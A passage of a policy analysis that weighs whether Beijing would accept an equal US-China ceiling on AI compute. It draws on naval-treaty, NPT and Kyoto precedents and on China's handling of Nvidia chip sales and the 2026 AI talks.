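Suppose Beijing sees a one-in-five chance that Chinese chip output follows the high path. If output does follow it, China would hold 16 million H100e at the end of 2029 under a ceiling of 16 million, but only 10 million if it had accepted a limit of 10 million because its factories seemed unlikely to fill a higher one. By this rough calculation, the higher ceiling is worth an extra 1.2 million H100e on average, or about 40 percent of what China would hold when the agreement began.

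However, China already has this option, because no treaty limits how many AI chips it may own. A ceiling can only reduce the number it is allowed. The chance of a surprise gives Beijing a reason to prefer a high ceiling to a low one, but not to no agreement at all.

The option might also disappear just when China wanted to use it. If Chinese output grew rapidly, Washington would probably want to renegotiate or leave, especially if it had agreed to the ceiling because it expected China to stay far below it.

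### Equal legal status

An equal compute ceiling would give China the same legal standing as the United States, however much compute each country owned. Chinese leaders could present that at home as recognition, and Chinese diplomats could cite it as a precedent in negotiations over other limits.

Japan's naval diplomacy between the world wars suggests how much a government can care about having an equal limit, even one it cannot reach. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States could each have. Its chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, reasoned that Japan could not win a building race against the Americans, so a treaty that also limited them was worth having. His successors disagreed. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of talks in London after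 the other powers refused its demand for a common upper limit. Its leaders gave up a real restraint on a stronger rival partly because they could not get an equal number, even though Japanese shipyards could not have matched American ones under a common limit. Once the treaties lapsed, the United States outbuilt Japan by a wide margin.

A formally equal ceiling could help preserve the actual gap in compute between China and the United States. American negotiators could answer every request for relief from export controls by pointing out that China already had the same limit as the United States. China would also have accepted inspections and given up the right to exceed the ceiling later, which is a lot to concede for a symbol. Still, this doesn't show that equal status is worth nothing to China, and only Beijing's own statements and conduct can show how much it would concede for it.

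### Trading the unused room

China could also trade room it doesn't need for something it does, for example by selling allowances, as Plan A would permit.

Under a treaty between two countries, China could sell its unused allowance only to its rival, the United States. With a ceiling of 40 million H100e, China would have about 35 million unused at the end of 2028. If it sold 10 million of that, the American limit would rise to 50 million, and the ratio of American to Chinese compute would go from 8 to 1 back to 10 to 1. The sale would weaken the limit on American compute that made the ceiling valuable to China.

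A swap could avoid this. China might accept a lower limit for itself, say 30 million instead of 40 million, in return for foreign memory or chipmaking tools. On the central path, the lower limit would not constrain China until 2032, and the United States would gain no extra room. American negotiators would know how little China was giving up, but they might still concede something for a limit that would constrain China in the 2030s.

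### Germany's naval allowance of 1935

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from owning submarines and building large battleships. In June 1935, Britain agreed that the German navy could grow to 35 percent of the combined tonnage of the navies of the British Commonwealth. The Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935) describes this ratio as permanent. If no other treaty limited British tonnage, Germany's allowance would depend on the ships Britain actually had, so it would grow whenever Britain built more. Germany could have up to 45 percent of the Commonwealth's submarine tonnage, or up to 100 percent after giving notice and discussing it with Britain.

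Hansard (1935), the record of the British Parliament, gives the Admiralty's conversion of these percentages into tons. Germany could have 403,008 tons in all, including 166,163 tons of battleships. A German newspaper claimed a larger battleship allowance of 183,750 tons, according to a press report of the time in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. That is 35 percent of the 525,000 tons Britain had under the original Washington treaty, while the Admiralty started from a later, lower total. The two battleship allowances differed by about half the tonnage of a large battleship. Negotiators who agreed on a compute ceiling could have a similar dispute over which chips to count.

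German yards could not build up to the limit quickly. British and German naval experts expected Germany to reach it in 1942 at the earliest, so filling it would take about seven years. Winston Churchill opposed the agreement, and his war memoir (online edition, Distributed Proofreaders Canada 2019) compares what Germany was allowed with what it had when war began in 1939.

| Type of ship | Allowed | Ready or nearly ready in 1939 |
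|---|---|---|
| Battleships and battlecruisers | 5 | 2 |
| Aircraft carriers | 2 | 0 |
| Cruisers | 21 | 11 |
| Destroyers | 64 | 25 |

Germany had built 38 of these 92 ships, or 41 percent. Steel was short, and the army and air force had first claim on it. Churchill concluded that the agreement had not restrained German shipbuilding in practice. He wrote in one passage that the allowance would keep the yards fully busy for "at least ten years", but in another he put it at five or six.

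Churchill wrote that Germany built up to the full limit only in submarines, invoked the clause that allowed it to match Britain, and had 57 when the war began. Hansard's *Admiralty Office*, the record of a debate in July 1935, shows that Colonel Gretton, a member of Parliament, had warned that scattered factories could make the parts of a submarine and a shipyard could then assemble them fast. Under a compute ceiling, China might likewise use its room to make whatever chips its factories could produce most easily, such as Huawei's 950PR, which has slower memory.

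Hitler ended the agreement in April 1939, less than four years after it was signed and well before Germany could have reached the general limit. The German Government argued in its memorandum that its offer had depended on a friendly British policy, but that was at best part of the truth. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Joachim von Ribbentrop after the Conclusion of the German-British Naval Treaty*, Hitler had assured the head of his navy before the end of June 1935 that Germany would eventually bring the fleet to full strength and use it against Britain.

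The Anglo-German case is evidence against Premise 1, because Germany gained a lot from an allowance it never filled. Britain accepted a larger German navy than Versailles allowed, about four times as large by one MP's estimate. Best (1981), in *The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935 and Aspect of Appeasement*, notes that critics have often blamed the agreement for damaging the common front of Britain, France and Italy against Hitler and embittering relations between Britain and France. Germany also kept and used an option to build more submarines. The case is little guide to the value of halting a leading state's buildup, since Britain could still build within its other treaties and any British increase raised the German allowance.

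But Germany's main gain was that Britain gave up an existing prohibition. China is not prohibited from owning AI chips or making its own, so a ceiling alone would not lift any prohibition. The US export controls are the nearest equivalent to Versailles, so Germany's experience better fits a ceiling that comes with relief from them. Even that comparison is loose, because Versailles restricted what Germany could build, while the controls restrict what others may sell to China.

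Warships also stayed useful far longer than chips do. Members of Parliament in 1935 treated a battleship as obsolete after about 20 years, so a ship that Germany finished in 1942 could have served into the 1960s. If 10 percent of the remaining chips retire each year, half of those installed in 2027 will be gone by 2034, and the rest will be much worse than newer chips. Germany could plan to build up to its allowance over a generation, but China would have to keep replacing chips just to hold its position.

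### The right to peaceful nuclear technology

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, allows only five of its members to have nuclear weapons. Article IV affirms that all members have an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The article's second paragraph commits them to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Countries without a nuclear industry had pressed for that commitment, presumably because they doubted that the right would be much use without supplies.

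Suppliers restricted their sales anyway. In 1974 India, which had not signed the treaty, tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporting countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines ask members to show restraint in selling technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel, because plants that do either can also make material for bombs. Many developing countries have complained that these restrictions undermine Article IV.

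Iran had to wait decades to use its right. A German company began building a power reactor at Bushehr in 1975 and stopped around the time of the 1979 revolution. Germany later declined to finish the reactor, and Russia agreed to take over in 1995. It first supplied electricity in 2011, 36 years after work began. For enrichment, Iran got centrifuge designs from a smuggling network rather than wait for foreign help. It had installed about 19,000 centrifuges by the time it signed a nuclear deal with six world powers in 2015. The deal let it keep enriching uranium with about 5,000 of them.

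Throughout the dispute over its enrichment program, Iran cited Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as its legal ground, while the United States denied that the article covered enrichment. The article supplied no centrifuges, but it gave Iran a legal argument that it could still use decades later, once its engineers were able to enrich uranium. This supports the case for keeping an option open before a state can use it.

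The United Arab Emirates traded away the same right. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, it gave up enrichment and reprocessing, which it had no capacity to do, and gained access to American nuclear technology. A South Korean company then led the construction of four reactors, the last of which began commercial operation in 2024. Other factors also helped, including plenty of money. China would be making a similar trade if it swapped unused headroom for memory or tools.

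Few countries have left the NPT over the suppliers' restrictions. North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal, and in 1995 the members agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. This is only weak evidence that they valued Article IV, because many mainly wanted to keep their neighbours from getting nuclear weapons.

Unlike a compute ceiling, Article IV sets no numerical limit. It also includes a promise of supply, which a ceiling would lack unless the negotiators added relief from export controls. Nuclear technology also changes slowly. A reactor can run for 40 to 60 years, and the electricity from Bushehr was about as useful in 2011 as it would have been in 1985. If compute becomes decisive within a few years, as Anthropic and Kokotajlo expect, a right that China could exercise only in 2035 might be worth very little. The nuclear comparison is stronger if, as Brookings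 believes, the benefits come gradually from useful applications.

### Surplus emission allowances under the Kyoto Protocol

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrial countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012. Russia and Ukraine agreed not to exceed their 1990 levels, which was easy because their heavy industry had shrunk after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia had allowances for about 16.6 billion tonnes over the five years and used roughly two-thirds of them. Ukraine had 4.6 billion and used less than half.

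Neither country needed this room, but Article 17 of the protocol let governments trade it. In 2009 Japan agreed to pay Ukraine roughly €300 million for allowances to emit 30 million tonnes. Premise 1 is false here, since Ukraine earned money from permission for emissions it was never going to produce.

The earnings were small compared with the surplus, though. The Japanese purchase took only about 1 percent of Ukraine's unused allowances, and Russia sold hardly any of its own directly. Both countries also converted some allowances into credits for projects that were supposed to cut emissions. The United States, which had been expected to be the largest buyer, had rejected the protocol in 2001, and the recession after 2008 reduced demand from the others. By 2012 an allowance was worth less than €1. That year governments restricted the use of leftover allowances in the next period, and several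 likely buyers promised not to buy any.

A market in compute allowances would start with even fewer buyers than the market in emissions allowances, although its one buyer, the United States, might be much more eager. American companies want more chips every year, and under a ceiling they could get more room only from China. The larger difference is strategic, because extra American compute is exactly what China would want a ceiling to prevent, whereas Japan's extra emissions did no particular harm to Ukraine.

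Emission allowances also kept their value for longer than compute allowances would. The climate responds mainly to the total amount of gas that countries emit over many years, so an allowance was as useful in 2012 as in 2008, and countries expected to be able to save their surplus for later. China could not save unused compute in this way. If it left 35 million H100e of its allowance unused in 2028, it could not run 70 million in 2029 to compensate. China would therefore do better to lease its unused allowance by the year than to hold it or sell it permanently, especially since on the central path it would need the whole 40 million itself by the end of 2032.

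Russia gained more from its power to bring the Kyoto Protocol into force than from its surplus emission allowances. After the United States withdrew, the protocol could not take effect unless Russia ratified it. In May 2004 the European Union settled its terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, President Putin publicly linked the two issues, and Russia ratified the protocol that November. A compute agreement between two countries would also need China's signature, so Beijing could ask for relief from export controls in return for signing, even if both sides considered the unused headroom worthless.

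## What Beijing has asked for and refused

None of the Chinese government statements discussed below takes a position on an equal compute ceiling. Washington does not appear to have proposed one, so Beijing has had nothing to respond to. The best clues to what it might accept are its requests in past talks, the foreign chips it let Chinese companies buy, and its attitude to arms control. Four hypotheses predict different behaviour from Beijing.

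| Beijing would accept a ceiling | What China would probably do |
|---|---|
| Only with foreign AI chips | Ask for chips, and buy the ones Washington allows |
| Only with foreign memory or chipmaking tools | Ask for memory or tools, and hold back imported chips that compete with Chinese ones |
| Without relief, because it restrains the United States | Propose limits on American AI, and keep pressing for them when Washington refuses relief |
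| Not at all | Refuse any limit on what China may build, even in return for relief |

Beijing's requests for relief from US chip export controls don't show what it would give up in return. Most of the record concerns trade talks in which nobody offered to limit AI.

### Geneva and the request for memory

The only official US-China talks on AI before 2026 took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Singer recalls that the Chinese delegates wanted the export controls lifted. McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, writes that they complained about the controls on AI chips. Both accounts are American, but the Chinese foreign ministry also said in a statement after the talks that China had protested against US restrictions on its AI sector.

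Singer adds that a "chips for safety" deal was rejected in 2024. He does not say what safety commitments China would have made, and a promise to test models, for example, would be a much smaller concession than a limit on how many chips the country may own.

China's most specific known request was for easier US rules on HBM. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported, from unnamed sources, that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington they wanted this as part of a trade deal. Washington had just agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, so Beijing seems to have cared more about parts for Chinese chips than about finished American ones. This is the best single piece of evidence that China would want HBM in return for a ceiling, but it comes from one newspaper report, and nothing in it suggests that China offered to limit its AI.

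China has also won relief from export controls without accepting any limit on AI. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List. China responded in October with broad controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need and whose supply China dominates. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, both governments suspended their new measures for a year. While Beijing can win relief this way, it has less reason to accept a ceiling in return for it.

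### The restrictions on buying Nvidia's chips

If Beijing mainly wanted foreign chips, it should have welcomed the sales that Washington approved. Chinese officials obstructed most of them instead.

- July and August 2025: The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, about two weeks after Washington agreed to resume sales. Officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors, hidden features that would let an outsider control them.
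- September 2025: The same regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker card that Nvidia had designed for China.
- January 2026: Reuters reported that Chinese customs had told its agents not to let H200s into the country, and that officials had told companies to buy them only when necessary. Later that month it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for a few large companies.
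- May 2026: Washington had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had not delivered any H200s to them, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis from a leading university in Shanghai.

The first deliveries followed in August. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports that the Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. If large Chinese companies have obtained about 50,000 H200s, as estimated earlier, China has received about one in 18 of the approved chips.

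US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Fudan University objects that American officials blame Chinese buyers and ignore the conditions Washington attached to the sales. Those conditions may well have deterred buyers, but they can't explain the 2025 restrictions, which came first.

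### Why Beijing held the chips back

One explanation is that Beijing was protecting its own chipmakers. Trump said in May that China had not approved the H200 because "they want to develop their own", and Bessent gave the same reason in November. Both men had to defend the sales against critics in Washington, so they had an interest in describing China as reluctant. But Chinese policy also fits this explanation. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were considering whether to make companies buy a set ratio of Chinese chips to H200s. The Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 Five-Year Plan call for "extraordinary measures" to make decisive breakthroughs in several technologies, including integrated circuits.

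Protection would not have gained Huawei many sales in 2026, because memory supply limited its output and it was already raising prices. The benefit would come later, because developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips are harder to win over, and Chinese factories are more likely to invest if they expect to have the market to themselves.

Distrust is another explanation. Fudan University says that the American requirement to send the chips through the United States for testing increased Chinese fears of tampering and backdoors. Members of Congress had already proposed a law that would make exported chips report their location. Fudan also argues that accepting the levy and the testing could look like recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain. It adds that China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on a supply it considers unstable.

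Fear of being cut off is a good reason for China not to depend on future chip deliveries, but a poor reason to refuse one that is on offer, since Washington cannot take back chips that have arrived. Fear of backdoors would justify refusing even one delivery, but Beijing has let some H200s in, so its officials apparently think the backdoor risk is tolerable for some uses.

Beijing may also have been holding out for better terms. Refusing the H200 could have led Nvidia to lobby for lighter conditions or for permission to sell its stronger Blackwell chips. If that was the plan, it had not worked by November. Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, and Trump spoke of Blackwell sales only in two or three years. Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks* reports that when a reporter asked whether Beijing was negotiating to buy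 less advanced chips, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun neither confirmed nor denied it and referred to China's earlier criticism of the controls.

The orders for more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s help a little to distinguish between these explanations. The card complies with US controls, so it should avoid the testing and the levy. If Beijing only wanted to protect Huawei, it would presumably block the card, as it reportedly blocked the RTX Pro 6000D. The cards have only been ordered so far, but if they reach China in large numbers, that would suggest the American conditions mattered a good deal.

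Protectionism and distrust together probably explain most of the record. Both lead Beijing to let companies import some foreign chips when Chinese ones are inadequate, while keeping most of the market for Huawei and its rivals. This weakens the hypothesis that Beijing would accept a ceiling only if it also got foreign chips. China has mostly declined those chips when they came without a ceiling, so offering them would give it little reason to accept one. If Beijing declined them as a bargaining tactic, however, it might respond very differently to an offer of Blackwell chips without conditions.

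### AI companies, chipmakers and security officials

Chinese AI companies want foreign chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Early in 2026 the US Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions for the H200. Nvidia consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others, which suggested edits, and an Nvidia lawyer passed on their position to US officials. It is unclear whether the Department adopted any of the edits. This account comes from the Straits Times, which cites a congressional committee's summary of the lawyer's testimony. The companies probably would not have suggested edits if they had expected never to buy the chips.

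Those companies have mostly lost the argument in Beijing. They would gain most from a ceiling that came with foreign chips. A ceiling without relief from export controls would subject them to inspections and a compute limit without giving them better hardware.

Chipmakers have the opposite interest in finished chips. Chinese designs made up just over 41 percent of AI chips shipped in China in 2025, according to Fudan University, so foreign designs still held more than half of a market that Huawei and Cambricon want. But chipmakers would disagree with each other about other relief. Foreign HBM would help Huawei and SMIC but hurt CXMT just as its own HBM reached the market. Foreign tools would help all of these companies but take sales from China's toolmakers.

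This makes tools the easiest relief for Beijing to agree on at home, but they are also the relief Washington is least likely to give. The August 2025 request was for memory, which suggests that Huawei's shortage mattered more to Beijing than CXMT's long-term interest. CXMT has since sent HBM3E samples to customers, so Beijing could weigh the two differently now.

Security officials worry about backdoors and dependence on a rival, and the Cyberspace Administration acted on those worries in 2025. The armed forces may see it differently, because military researchers, like AI companies, may simply want the best chips they can get. Reuters reported that a US-blacklisted Chinese university with deep ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) bought H200s in October 2026. Security officials would probably also be the strongest opponents of foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres, and relief from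 export controls on chips, memory or tools would not address that objection.

### The AI talks of 2026

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks on AI. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that chip controls were "not a major topic of discussion". Trump first said the issue "didn't come up", but later said that it did and that "something could happen on that". Fudan University calls chips the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks, so at least some Chinese scholars see the chip controls and the talks as linked. It expects the two governments to negotiate over chips in phases instead of seeking one comprehensive deal.

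The first round of the AI dialogue took place in September as part of the regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trading AI commitments for relief would be fairly easy there, because those consultations already deal with tariffs. Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

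Neither government seems to have proposed a limit on compute. Bessent's agenda for the November round consisted of methods for testing models before release, ways to keep humans in command, and incident alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By early December, neither side appeared to have published results from that round.

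The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked to settle the matter through "consultation and cooperation", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that at the summit Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. China's official account did not mention AI chips, according to CNA. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to involve humans in any major military decision that uses AI. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US,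 China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Beijing kept talking about AI safety while Washington was tightening the controls. By contrast, in July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan. So relief from the controls does not seem to be a condition for discussing AI, although it could still be a condition for accepting a limit. Nothing China has agreed to so far restricts what it can build, which makes the talks easy to continue.

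China's requests also seem to have become more modest. In Geneva its delegates wanted the controls lifted, and in 2025 officials reportedly asked for easier rules on one component. By November 2026, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought Beijing's priority was to "stop this spiral of additional export controls". NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes her and says the personal warmth between the leaders may be Beijing's best strategy for doing so. If she is right, China might value a promise of no new controls in a negotiation over a ceiling, and would value it more if Congress were about to pass the MATCH Act's wider tool controls.

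Little in China's statements suggests that it would accept a ceiling just to restrain the United States. Xi spoke of risks that both countries share and did not ask Washington to slow down. The best hint of such a motive is Bessent's remark in May that China was interested in discussing guardrails because America was ahead. But Bessent had every reason to credit American strength, and the guardrails he was describing were meant to keep AI models away from criminals and terrorists.

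Beijing's silence is still weak evidence that it does not want a ceiling. Chinese diplomats might have kept quiet because a proposal to limit American AI would have had little chance. According to VOA, Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes any global regulation that would control or stifle AI.

### Would Beijing treat a ceiling as arms control?

McGuire argues that Beijing would see any limit on its AI as arms control and resist it. He reports that leading PLA strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He adds that American and Soviet leaders agreed to their first real nuclear limits only after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that Chinese leaders have never been through anything comparable. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*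 reports that he also said the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow.

China's position on nuclear weapons supports him in part. In August 2025, when Trump said he wanted nuclear talks with China and Russia, the Chinese foreign ministry said that expecting China to join was neither reasonable nor realistic. It argued that China's arsenal is far smaller and that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut first. China is also far behind the United States in compute.

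But an equal ceiling would meet part of that complaint, since China would not have to make cuts or accept a lower limit than the United States. If Beijing objects mainly to agreements that would lock in its inferiority, it should dislike an equal ceiling less than most other limits. If it objects to any limits and inspections, making the ceiling equal would not change its position.

China has accepted some limits under treaties that apply to many countries. It signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in September 1996, two months after its last announced test, but has never ratified it. It also belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which international inspectors visit Chinese sites. China accepted the test ban only after finishing the tests it wanted, which suggests Beijing would be readier to sign a compute ceiling after a period of rapid growth than in 2027, when its factories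 are still small. McGuire would probably reply that a signature means little, since he thinks China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments.

Li Bin, an arms control scholar at Tsinghua University, has explained Chinese nuclear policy partly as an effort not to fall behind in technology, because many Chinese strategists believe that a backward country invites attack. On this view, Beijing would care more about whether China could keep up technologically under the ceiling than about whether the ceiling was equal. Without access to chipmaking tools, China could fall behind even if the ceiling allowed it far more chips than it could make.

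China's stated principles also favour relief. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 asserts that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposes unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. An equal ceiling would suit the first principle, but Beijing would find it awkward to praise the agreement while the export controls stayed in place. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that Beijing also wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Beijing has still dealt with Washington directly.

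### The case for a patient follower

A fast follower, a country that copies the leader's advances quickly and cheaply, might accept slower progress at the frontier because it does not need to build the best model first and benefits when the leader slows down.

The follower's advantage comes partly from better algorithms. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance halves about every eight months. If a country's best model depended only on its total compute, the follower's delay would be:

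delay in months = 8 × log₂(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute)

The delay would be about 30 months at the 14 to 1 ratio projected earlier for the end of 2026. If a ceiling froze the American stock, the delay would fall to about 19 months by the end of 2029 (a ratio of 5 to 1). If that stock instead doubled every year, the delay would grow to about 42 months by then (a ratio of 38 to 1).

The estimates of China's lag are too high, since McGuire puts China only eight months behind today. Developers train any one model on only part of a country's compute, and Chinese companies also learn from American models and rent chips abroad. The halving time might also lengthen if a ceiling left researchers with less compute for experiments. But the direction of the change is probably right, and that change gives China a reason to want a ceiling even without relief from export controls.

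Chinese policy fits this strategy fairly well. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 does not promise the world's best model, but it sets targets for adoption, including the use of AI agents and AI-enabled devices by more than 70 percent of the population by 2027. Fudan University argues that China might not be the first to define the most powerful model, but could be the first to put AI to work on an industrial scale. It cites a gap of only 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models in March 2026 on Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences. If Chinese leaders share this view, they would see a race to superintelligence as the contest they are most likely to lose, and slower progress at the frontier would give them more time to lead in adoption.

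However, a strategy based on adoption needs many chips, because every factory, hospital and phone user relying on a model adds to the compute needed to run it. Even if China were content to follow the frontier, it would therefore still want memory for its 950DTs. It would do even better if American companies slowed down voluntarily, because the frontier would then slow without China having to accept inspectors or a limit.
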